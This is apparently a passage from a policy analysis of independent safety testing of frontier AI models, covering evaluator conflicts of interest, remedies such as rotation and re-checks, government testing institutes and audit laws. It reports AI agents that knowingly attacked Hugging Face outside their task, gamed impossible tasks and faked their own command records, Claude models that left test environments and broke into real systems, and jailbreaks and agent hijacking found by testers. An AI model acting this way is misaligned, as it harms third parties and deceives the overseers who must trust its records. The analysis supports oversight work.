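Past collaboration can create another kind of interest. Apollo Research is assessing whether OpenAI's models try to subvert controls. It previously worked with OpenAI to test training methods meant to prevent such behaviour. That experience should help Apollo know where to look, but it also means Apollo may be judging methods on which it has already published views.

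### Jobs, shares and offices

The example of the $30 million favour assumed that a favour costs the developer more than it is worth to the recipient, but the reverse may be true of a job offer. A developer may want to hire a good evaluator anyway, so the offer costs it little, while the evaluator might gain several years' worth of a non-profit salary. Nobody has to mention the evaluation, because the evaluator can work out alone that a harsh report might reduce the chance of an offer.

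AEF-1's checklist includes a question on whether evaluation staff also work for the developer. Bak-Coleman reports that one evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, and that METR still correctly answered "No". He learned of the talks from METR's own published disclosures, but the standard would not have required METR to disclose them. The standard also has no question about recent employment. Bak-Coleman gives the example of a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a report that covered OpenAI. Some scientific journals have authors declare interests from the previous four years.

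Former employees may also own shares. Koivula and Tlaie note that people who leave AI companies often can't sell their equity for some time, so an evaluator hired from a developer could lose money by publishing a damaging finding. Barring evaluators who have worked in the industry would exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Miles Brundage, a former team leader at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes outside audits (MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026)).

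Some of the ties between evaluators and AI companies are social. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with staff from AI laboratories, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Robin Bloomfield, a safety consultant with experience in nuclear power, told NPR that expert evaluators have probably crossed paths professionally with the people they assess.

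*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the ties between investors, charities and evaluators. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators, and staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman compares this to oil companies funding a charity that funds their environmental inspectors. These ties could allow influence, but they don't show that anyone changed a finding. He quotes a sensible test from METR's own policy: whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

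### Is METR an independent check?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on the company, for reasons that include METR's social ties, size, finances and lack of authority. Gyges published the essay four days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested METR as an embedded evaluator.

Gyges judges social ties by the standard for accountants, who generally could not audit people they had lived with or been in a relationship with. METR replies, in effect, that it discloses conflicts and has a policy that weighs them against the skills a project needs. Disclosure lets readers discount a report, but they can't know how much to discount it. METR could do better by keeping staff with close ties off the relevant assessments, though its small size makes that difficult.

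Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, only some of whom evaluate models, against thousands at Anthropic. This gap matters less than it seems to, because every inspector has fewer staff than the industry it inspects, and two outside researchers found serious flaws in OpenAI's monitoring within three weeks. But a small team can answer only a few questions at a time, and METR has had trouble hiring enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR's new funding should help, but it competes with the laboratories for the same people.

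The financial argument has two parts. First, Gyges says METR would have to pay millions of dollars for the tokens it gets free. This is a fair objection, and a public funder could meet it by paying for the computing. Second, METR has ties to Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient Giving once supported the research centre from which METR split off, and it later funded a RAND Corporation programme that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. Even if this is right, METR has other donors, so it depends less on this one. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators from the opposite direction,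 for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement better known for alarm about AI than for leniency.

METR's lack of legal authority seems the most serious of the objections, since Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges calls it the least of them. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was not an audit and did not provide meaningful oversight, partly because it had no right to disclose its findings. Its position at Anthropic has since improved, because the terms agreed a month after Gyges wrote let it publish without the company's approval.

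Gyges is right that METR is not comparable to a bank regulator, but METR's findings can still have value. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning, and a report with known conflicts of interest can still contain evidence that others can check. The New York Fed's experience suggests that legal authority would not remove the danger from friendship and shared offices.

### Which remedies would work for AI

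Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, run by an independent non-profit. The fund would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for a leading company in 2025. This would remove the most obvious pressure on a paid evaluator such as Accenture, because Anthropic could no longer drop it over a harsh report. It would change less for METR, which takes no fees, and would not address job offers, shares or free tokens. The companies could also gain influence over the fund by threatening to stop contributing, unless the law required them to pay.

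In the running case, the public funder can pay the contractor directly, without a pool. It needs to set the fee in advance, as the researchers did in Gujarat, and make it high enough to cover the cost of doing the work properly.

Random assignment would stop a developer from choosing a lenient evaluator, but it needs many suitable candidates. If only five teams can audit a frontier model and a developer releases four models a year, each team will audit that developer almost once a year on average. The auditors will expect to work with the developer again, which gives both sides a reason to do each other favours. Random assignment might also send biologists to test a model's cyber skills. The funder could at least choose at random among the teams qualified for each kind of test, and pay to train more of them.

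Rotation deals more directly with capture. Koivula and Tlaie propose that an assessor that works with a single company be replaced after a set period, as Britain requires for the auditors of listed companies. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, so an assessor can quickly become familiar with a developer. But METR's later reviews probably benefited from what it learned in the earlier ones. Replacing a third of the team each year would keep some of that knowledge while bringing in people who are not yet used to the developer's habits.

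Re-checks by a second team are the most broadly useful remedy because they can expose testers who are bribed, captured or lazy. In AI, the second team needs the same model version and records as the first, and nearly the same access, but a developer may object to letting in more outsiders. The funder should therefore write the re-check into the original contract. It should also choose the second team from another professional circle, such as government scientists or academics, because two teams that share an office and donors may overlook the same things.

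*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) makes the more ambitious suggestion that governments license private regulators. Governments would set the safety outcomes they want and require AI companies to buy oversight from the licensed firms. These firms would compete to find better methods, and a firm that failed to achieve the outcomes would lose its licence. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in how such a market would work. The FRONTIER Act, an American bill, would similarly require the largest developers to retain an independent verifier, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*.

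If the developers choose among licensed firms, they may choose the most lenient, as the factories in Gujarat did. The threat of losing a licence is supposed to deter leniency, but the government can revoke a licence only if it learns that a firm has been lenient. Competition could then encourage more leniency, because an honest firm would lose customers long before a lenient one lost its licence.

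How the government pays the firms also matters. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modelled such a market with evolutionary game theory, in which firms gradually copy the most profitable strategies. They warn against paying regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour. When regulators are vigilant, companies behave safely, so there is nothing to catch and vigilance stops paying. Regulators then relax, and companies become reckless again. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government discovers that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught.

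That rule also gives a contractor less reason to invent findings, because a clean report earns the same fee as a damaging one. For a small non-profit, losing the fee may be a more credible threat than a fine it could never pay. But the fee would have to be large to outweigh a valuable favour, and the government would still have to discover what the contractor had missed. If re-checks had a 10% chance of finding the flaw in the earlier example, a contractor that expected $40 million in future fees would face an expected loss of only $4 million for hiding it, in return for a favour worth up to $30 million.

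## Testing by government

A public funder can also test the model with its own staff instead of hiring a contractor. Holmstrom and Milgrom's results on grouping tasks don't cover this option, because their principal delegates every task. *Job Design, Delegation, and Cooperation* (Itoh, 1993) allows the principal to do a task itself.

### When the funder should keep a task

Itoh's principal has two tasks and can't do both. It may hire one agent for one task and do the other itself, hire one agent for both, or hire two agents. It sees a single result, the sum of the two efforts plus random error, and pays each agent a share of it. In the running case, the result might be how well the model serves the public in its first year, accidents included.

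Suppose an effort of e costs e²/2, whoever makes it. A laboratory that receives a share a of the result works until another unit of effort costs it a. The funder keeps 1 − a, so it tests until another unit costs it 1 − a. A larger share for the laboratory therefore weakens the funder's reason to test. The best share for the laboratory is 1/(2 + r·s²), where r is the laboratory's risk aversion and s² the error variance, as in formula (7). With two contractors, the best share for each is 1/(1 + r·s²), because their shares don't affect any effort by the funder.

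The table gives the net value of each arrangement, calculated from Itoh's model.

| r·s² | Funder does the testing | Two contractors | One contractor for both, if the tasks don't compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

If the result is precise, the funder should delegate everything, since strong bonuses then expose contractors to little risk. If the result is noisy, a second contractor is expensive to motivate, while the funder needs no bonus to care about its own model. The funder should therefore keep the testing once r·s² exceeds about 0.41. A year without accidents is a very noisy sign of good safety work, so by this analysis a government tester is the better choice in the running case.

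The funder has to be reasonably good at testing, though. When r·s² is 1, the funder loses its advantage over a second contractor if the same testing costs it about 1.6 times what it would cost the contractor.

Itoh also finds that the principal should never delegate work that makes the agents' own tasks easier. Agents would do only as much of it as helps reduce their own burden, and would ignore that they also respond more to a bonus when their tasks are easier. A government might therefore supply secure computers and classified knowledge about weapons to every tester, even if contractors run most of the tests.

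But Itoh's principal does the testing itself and keeps the benefit. A government's testers are civil servants who earn a wage and don't get richer when a model is safer. They are agents too, so the government has to find and motivate them much as it would a safety contractor.

### A funder in a hurry

The model also assumes that the funder cares about the whole result. A minister who has promised to launch a national AI model before an election may care more about meeting that date than about an accident three years later. When r·s² is 1, a funder that counts all the harm does 0.67 units of testing, a funder that counts only half does 0.33, and a separate contractor does 0.5. The contractor would do more testing than any funder that counts less than three quarters of the harm.

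Hiring a contractor doesn't solve the problem if the same minister writes the contract, because a minister who undervalues testing will also offer too little for it. The decision has to come from someone else, such as a legislature, or from the same government before it is under deadline pressure.

The American institute's mandate contains this conflict. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists evaluating dangerous capabilities among the centre's duties. It also lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and helping ensure American dominance of international standards. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a department that also seeks investment from AI companies. Other industries have dealt with such conflicts by separating the bodies that regulate safety from those that promote the industry.

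### The British and American institutes

The American body opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its focus to competitiveness and foreign threats, as Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reports. It got its current name after President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

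The US centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). IFP, a think tank that wants the centre to grow, puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, thinks it needs close to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science director, agreed at a hearing that it could use more money, explaining, according to FedScoop, that qualified testers could easily earn more in the private sector.

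The British institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and advertised salaries of up to £145,000, which is high for the civil service but low for a frontier laboratory.

Neither institute was established by its own statute. A Commerce Secretary created the American one, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* notes, so another could close it. Both get access to unreleased models only by agreement with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026) reports further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

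The British institute still publishes many of its results, but the American centre stopped in mid-2026. The *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, and asks the White House to let it resume. The halt may not cover Chinese models, since the centre's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which a Chinese company released a week after the Journal's report.

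Its leadership has been unstable too. The Associated Press reports that the centre hired and fired a director within days in April 2026, and that the next one resigned after a few months. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that in October the administration was planning to move three senior officials to the White House. Supporters of the move expect it to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials close to the president will soften findings that embarrass the industry. Without published findings, outsiders cannot tell whether that happens.

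### What developers did with the findings

In several cases, a developer changed its product after a government test. OpenAI gave the American institute early access to ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. The testers combined two security flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent, which let them take control of the computer it was using about half the time. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had fixed the flaws within one business day.

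The same month, Anthropic described a jailbreak, found by government testers, that disguised harmful exchanges so that Anthropic's filters missed them. Anthropic said it had restructured its safeguards in response, rather than only blocking that method. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, which benefit from appearing cooperative, but the details are specific and unflattering enough to be credible.

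Both companies could fix these flaws without giving up a launch or much capability. Findings have had less effect where acting on them would have meant giving up more, or where the tester had no relationship with the developer. The two institutes published their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024, about a month after the model's release. The American testers got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases, and it stayed on sale. OpenAI released its fix for the GPT-5.5 jailbreak without a proper retest by the British institute. The American institute has also published security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. This may help customers choose a model, but the institute can't make DeepSeek fix the flaws.

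### Who can stop a release

Neither institute can stop a release. An American executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give federal agencies access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities. Developers don't need approval to release a model, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that they may do so even if the evaluators haven't finished.

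The administration completed the detailed framework in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them.

The government did halt two models that summer, using a different power. On June 12, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department required an export licence before any foreign person could use either model, even inside the United States. Both went offline worldwide for nearly three weeks. The government acted because of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said a trusted partner had found the flaw, and CNN identified the partner as Amazon, according to NDTV Profit's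 *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was.

Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, after his department assessed the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that Fable 5 returned to general use, but Mythos 5 went only to vetted American organisations. Neither side explained what had changed technically. OpenAI, which was launching GPT-5.6 at about the same time, agreed to a government request to release the model first to a small group of trusted partners.

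The episode shows that a government can use export law to stop a model without a law on AI testing, but export law is a poor substitute. The department did not publish any test that Anthropic had failed or any standard that the company later met. The government was also in a legal dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply chain risk in March. The halt might therefore look like punishment even if the danger was real, and a published finding would have helped to settle whether it was punishment.

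A public funder is in a stronger position than either institute. It can write into the contract that it will neither accept nor pay for a model until its testers have finished, and the laboratory agrees to this before any dispute arises.

### Testing through Scale AI

A government that lacks testers may have a company do the testing. In February 2025, the American institute chose Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf. The institute and Scale were to design the tests together, and Scale would run them for any developer that volunteered. Scale AI argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing facilities, which would be expensive and still too small to meet demand.

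The arrangement had weaknesses as a safety check. Scale's main business was supplying training data to AI developers, as FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* notes, so it might have had to fail its own customers' models. A company that both writes a test and sells training data could also sell data that helps a model pass.

The second weakness was that the developer decided whether to share its results with the institute. If ten models take a test, four fail, and developers share only the passes, the institute sees six passes and no failures.

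Scale named mathematics, reasoning and coding as the subjects of its tests, and told developers they could use the results to improve performance before release. Such a test is useful to a developer, but it measures work the market already rewards, and official backing for it could draw still more effort away from safety.

Scale's conflict of interest grew in June 2025, when Meta, which builds its own frontier models, bought 49% of the company for about $14 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. A funder that hires a commercial tester therefore needs the right to end the contract if the tester's ownership changes.

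### The Pentagon's independent test office

The American armed forces used to judge for themselves whether their new weapons worked, even though the officers running a weapons programme wanted it to go ahead. In 1983, Congress created a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation inside the Pentagon to oversee the forces' weapons tests. The president appoints the director with the Senate's approval, and the director reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

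By law, a major weapon can't go into full production until the office's director has reported on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The law also keeps the manufacturer's employees out of most of this testing and restricts the use of advisers who worked on the weapon's development. Scale's position would have been hard to defend under similar rules.

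The Pentagon may still buy a weapon after a damning report, but the director can make sure that Congress hears the bad news before the money is spent, which neither AI institute can do.

The law did not protect the office's budget or staff. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut it to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found duplicated work and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The office kept its legal duties, but with about half the staff it has to examine fewer weapons or examine each one less closely. OpenAI's Superalignment team similarly lost its computing power while formally keeping its mission.

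A statute for an AI tester would therefore need to provide funding as well as authority. Congress or a parliament could set a minimum budget, or fund the tester through a fee on each frontier model so that its budget grew with its workload. Neither would prevent regulatory capture, which reportedly also affected bank supervisors with secure public jobs.

### Who must be audited, and who picks the auditor

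Under audit laws, the government sets the rules and private organisations do most of the testing. In the main schemes and proposals, the developer usually chooses its own auditor.

| Scheme | Who faces an audit | Auditor | Who chooses the auditor | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, when the AI Office investigates | The AI Office or experts it appoints | The AI Office | Law; enforcement powers since August 2026 |
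| EU code of practice | Companies that signed, with exceptions | Outside evaluators | The developer | Voluntary; published in 2025 |
| California SB 813 | Developers that volunteer | Private bodies approved by the state | The developer | Bill introduced in 2025 |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody new | Auditors enrolled with the state | Depends on the law requiring the audit | Bill introduced in 2025 |
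| White House Accord | Companies that signed | Independent assessors | The developer | Voluntary; signed in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | The very largest American developers | Federally licensed verifiers | The developer | Bill introduced in July 2026 |

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest formal powers. It can demand access to a model, choose its own experts, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious risk. But it investigates particular problems and doesn't test every model before release. The code of practice provides for routine outside checks, but lets a developer skip them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

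As introduced, California's SB 813 offered developers some protection in injury lawsuits if a state-approved body certified them. That protection gives developers a reason to volunteer for certification, but also a reason to look for a lenient certifier. Another California bill, AB 1405, would regulate the auditors, regardless of which law called for the audit.

The Accord commits its signatories to internal monitoring teams, outside assessments and an independent board committee that receives the audit reports. Elon Musk and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed it, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). The commitment is "morally binding", according to its text, and the administration hasn't said how it will check whether companies keep it. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's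 new 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that a new White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days to recommend what the government should do about AI risks.

The verifiers that the FRONTIER Act would require would need a federal licence. To get one, they would have to show technical skill and independence from the AI industry, and they could lose it for misrepresentation. The bill also sets penalties of up to $1 million per day for each violation of its transparency and incident-reporting rules, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the audit requirement. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on the bill since its referral to two House committees on July 23.

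Fathom, a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, supports the bill but wants it to let the government make a company fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent" (Fathom, 2026). Without that power, the government might have to wait to act even if a verifier reported a serious weakness months before a release.

The bill's verification rule would also not cover many publicly funded projects. It applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. A smaller laboratory that trains a national model with public money would fall below both limits, so its funder would have to require an audit in the contract and choose the auditor.

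## The costs of coordination and of passing on information

The main drawback of separation is hand-off loss, the safety effort wasted because an outside checker has to learn the system and hears about some problems late. The laboratory also has to take time to help the checker, and more people learn its secrets.

### How large a loss the funder can accept

In the earlier example, one specialist worked 6 hours on capability for a bonus of 2, and the other worked 4 hours on safety for a fixed wage. Their net value was 20. If the hand-off wastes a share d of the safety hours, the net value becomes

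24(1 − d) − 4

Two generalists on fixed wages produce 16, and the specialists fall to that level when d is 1/6. The funder can do slightly better by lowering the capability bonus as d rises, because an hour of capability work is worth less when there is less useful safety work alongside it. With S = 4(1 − d) useful safety hours, the best bonus is S/2 and the net value is 4S + S²/4. The net value falls to 16 when S is about 3.3, the break-even point given earlier, which is still a loss of only about 17% of the safety hours.

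If the laboratory's engineers spend half an hour of their 6 hours answering the safety agent's questions, the break-even falls to about 9%. A more accurate capability score raises the break-even, because the funder can then offer a stronger bonus at less risk. With no error in the score, the break-even would be about 27%.

These figures assume that the funder could have hired generalists on fixed wages, which is doubtful if customers reward the laboratory for capability anyway. Suppose the market's reward works like a bonus of 2, and the generalists still spend 2 of their 12 hours on safety out of professional pride. Their net value is then 12, and the specialists do better until d reaches a third. If the generalists do no safety work, the specialists do better at any d. So the fact that outsiders waste a fifth of their time isn't enough reason for a funder to reject separation.

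A funder could estimate d by planting known flaws in a test model and paying insiders and outsiders equally to look for them. If the insiders find 12 in a week and equally skilled outsiders find 10, d is 1 − 10/12, or 1/6.

### What outside investigators missed at first

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which covers the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, shows in detail how outsiders lose time. The investigators, who worked at OpenAI for METR, planned to spend two days on site, starting on the evening of July 29, but made three visits and spent six days there.

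OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts of its agents' activity, and about 200 more when they asked. The full record of the message board the agents had used to coordinate arrived late on the last day of the first visit. On the second visit, the investigators took a random sample of messages and tried to find the agents that had written them. Of 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only 3. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied many more, bringing the total to about 1,300. The agents in this final collection accounted for well over 95% of activity on the board.

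Because of the missing material, the investigators did not learn until the third visit that agents had managed to fake some records of their own commands. They also discovered that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent.

The investigators' access took time to prepare even though OpenAI was cooperative. Cyber safeguards interfered with the AI model they used for analysis until OpenAI switched the safeguards off. OpenAI also had to raise their usage limit for the model from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for each new dataset.

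Most transcripts were extremely long, and the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents they considered unreliable. The agents used about $400,000 of free credits and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent overlooked a large amount of data for a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

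OpenAI's own staff would have faced the same mass of text, so the hand-off doesn't explain all of the unreliable reading. Insiders can also be slow. According to The Decoder, at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation that its models were responsible. But the gaps in the data arose because the investigators were outsiders, and two days would not have been enough to close them. In their first draft, the investigators said they could not draw confident conclusions.

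### How long reviews and negotiations take

METR's work for Anthropic gives some idea of the usual delay. METR (2026) lists the publication dates, and the reviews record when most of the work began. For the two reviews of Anthropic's August report, the table counts from the report's publication on August 14 (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

| Outside review | Start of the count | Published | Days |
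|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | August 20, 2025 | October 28, 2025 | 69 |
| Sabotage risk, Claude Opus 4.6 | February 11, 2026 | March 12, 2026 | 29 |
| Automated research, February report | March 6, 2026 | May 8, 2026 | 63 |
| Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI | July 29, 2026 | August 26, 2026 | 28 |
| Misalignment, August report | August 14, 2026 | October 20, 2026 | 67 |
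| Automated research, August report | August 14, 2026 | November 5, 2026 | 83 |

The table shows that a developer that releases a model every two or three months could have its next model ready before the outside review of the last one appears. Because the reviews differ in scope, the table can't show whether METR became faster with practice.

Redaction accounts for only part of the delay. For the Opus 4.6 sabotage review, METR (2026) submitted its final text to Anthropic on March 4, eight days before publication, and had to reword one minor point. For the February report on automated research, METR waited 11 days and didn't have to change anything. Much of the remaining time went to questions and answers. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR asked about more than two dozen points and dropped several objections after Anthropic explained facts that an insider might have known at the start.

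Some of these questions are worth the time, because an outsider who asks about things that insiders take for granted makes up for some of the information lost in the hand-off. In 2025, Anthropic told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic then revised parts of its report.

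The times in the table don't include the time the two sides took to agree to work together. OpenAI signed its November agreements at least six weeks after Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access, and Transluce's review under one of those agreements starts in December. A funder that began negotiating access only once a model was finished could spend the whole testing period on the contract.

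Duplicated tests also waste time. If a contractor spends one of its 4 hours repeating a test that the developer has already done well, that alone makes d 25%, which is past the break-even point. But a funder can't assume that the developer did the test well, and repeating it is sometimes how the funder finds out. OpenAI repeated the investigators' sampling and confirmed that most of the evidence was missing. Evaluators can avoid needless repetition by sharing results. For example, Anthropic let METR ask Apollo Research what it had seen when it tested an early version of Opus 4.

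### Findings that arrive too late

Suppose a flaw will cost the developer 10 if it stays in the model, and repairing it costs 2 before the main training run and 20 afterwards. The developer will repair the flaw if it learns of it before the run and leave it in place otherwise. If a contractor finds the flaw after the run, even an excellent report may leave the model unchanged. For flaws of this kind, d is close to 1. It is much lower for a hole in a filter that engineers can patch in an afternoon.

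Both of METR's early 2026 reviews for Anthropic came out after customers had begun using Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been public for weeks without a major incident. METR also accepted Anthropic's conclusion on automated research, despite criticizing the case for it, because of evidence that had appeared since the release. Relying on evidence from after release is a reasonable way to judge a model that turned out to be safe, but it would not have protected anyone from a dangerous one.

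Anthropic revised its report in response to the sabotage review, which led METR to withdraw two significant objections and six minor ones. The revisions improved the report, but the model it described was already in use. Late findings can be more useful for the next model. For example, after the 2025 review recommended avoiding unnecessary training pressure on a model's reasoning, Anthropic suggested steps in that direction for future models.

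### Who has to repair a fault

When two organisations share the work, a fault may involve both. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from a third party's test environment, or while interacting with one, and then broke into a real organisation's systems. To prevent a repeat, whoever runs the environment could seal it better, or the developer could train the model to stay within its task.

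The Hugging Face attack left even more room for argument. Many of the agents had been given cyber tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, which pushed them to look for ways to cheat. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs have this problem. A software store that OpenAI ran for the agents let them notice one another's activity. The models often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but they did it anyway. The benchmark's developers could remove the impossible tasks, while OpenAI could isolate the agents or change how it trained them. Wijk and colleagues did not say who should do what, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's repair plans.

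Each party has a reason to wait for another to pay for a repair. Suppose a fault does 10 units of harm each week, and either the developer can repair it for 8 units or the contractor can for 12. If they argue for three weeks, the delay does 30 units of harm, far more than either repair would cost. The funder's contract should therefore name a party that must act at once and let the two sides agree later on who pays.

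The developer has to repair flaws inside the model, since only the developer controls the training run. The contractor should repair its own test environment and pay for damage caused by faults there, or it will have too little reason to build the environment carefully. The developer should remain responsible for a flaw that both of them missed, even if the contractor's report was clean. Otherwise the developer could treat the outside check as insurance.

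### More places for secrets to leak

Every organisation that receives confidential material is another target for thieves. If a laboratory and four contractors each had an independent 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be almost 10%.

METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March 2026, one of its researchers ran AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an AI-written program that silently switched off its own login check. An attacker asked an agent for its access key and used the key for three weeks, spending about $600,000 in credits. METR didn't notice because it was used to heavy traffic and strange error messages. The credits were also free, so METR received no bill that would have shown the extra use.

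In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models began probing METR's systems. At about the same time, a mistake in one of METR's public tools made a database of unpublished data accessible, including some sensitive model outputs that should not have been stored there. An outside security researcher found the weakness and reported it, and METR believes the attackers did not find it.

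The stolen key worked only on public models, and METR has found no sign that anyone took sensitive information in either incident. The incidents show that evaluators attract attackers and that even a well-funded evaluator can make basic mistakes. A smaller contractor may have nobody whose main job is security. But a breach at an outside tester would probably do less damage than one at a laboratory, because most outside testers use a model through the developer's servers and never hold a copy of the weights.

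Precautions against leaks increase the amount of information lost in hand-offs. METR (2026) lets its researchers see transcripts only from models they are authorised to work on, and in the 2025 review only a small team could see Anthropic's material at first, so a colleague who could have answered a question may not have been allowed to hear it. Keeping the material on the developer's premises has a similar effect. Wijk and colleagues quote one agent's reasoning without knowing which agent produced it, because they lost track and couldn't look it up after leaving OpenAI's premises.

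### Ways to lower the loss

Studies of software development suggest that separation slows work more than it harms its quality. In *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development* (2003), Herbsleb and Mockus found that changes involving more than one site took about two and a half times as long as similar changes made at a single site, probably because they involved more people. In *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?* (2009), Bird, Nagappan and colleagues compared parts of Windows Vista built at one site with parts built at several, and found a negligible difference in failures after release. Both studies looked at sites within one company. A developer and its safety contractor also have secrets to protect and may want different results, so a funder should probably expect larger effects than these studies found.

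If extra people cause much of the delay, an embedded evaluator who can question an engineer directly should save time. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities. But embedding ties up scarce staff and risks capture, so it makes most sense for tasks that need deep access anyway, such as incident investigations.

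Standard interfaces, which are agreed formats for the records and answers that pass between the two sides, reduce the work of coordination. The transcripts from the Hugging Face attack had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them during their second visit. A contract that required timed logs would have spared them this work. METR also uses a standard list of assumptions for developers to confirm, and has put similar versions to OpenAI and Anthropic. A list like this saves both sides from starting again with each model, but someone still has to question the answers, as the correction about training pressure showed.

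Shared tools would spare contractors from building their own software to search a developer's logs, but they can also cause both sides to miss the same problems. That risk is especially high when an investigator relies on the developer's model to read evidence about that model. METR advised Anthropic to use several different AI models for its most important internal reviews, and an outside contractor has at least as much reason to do so.

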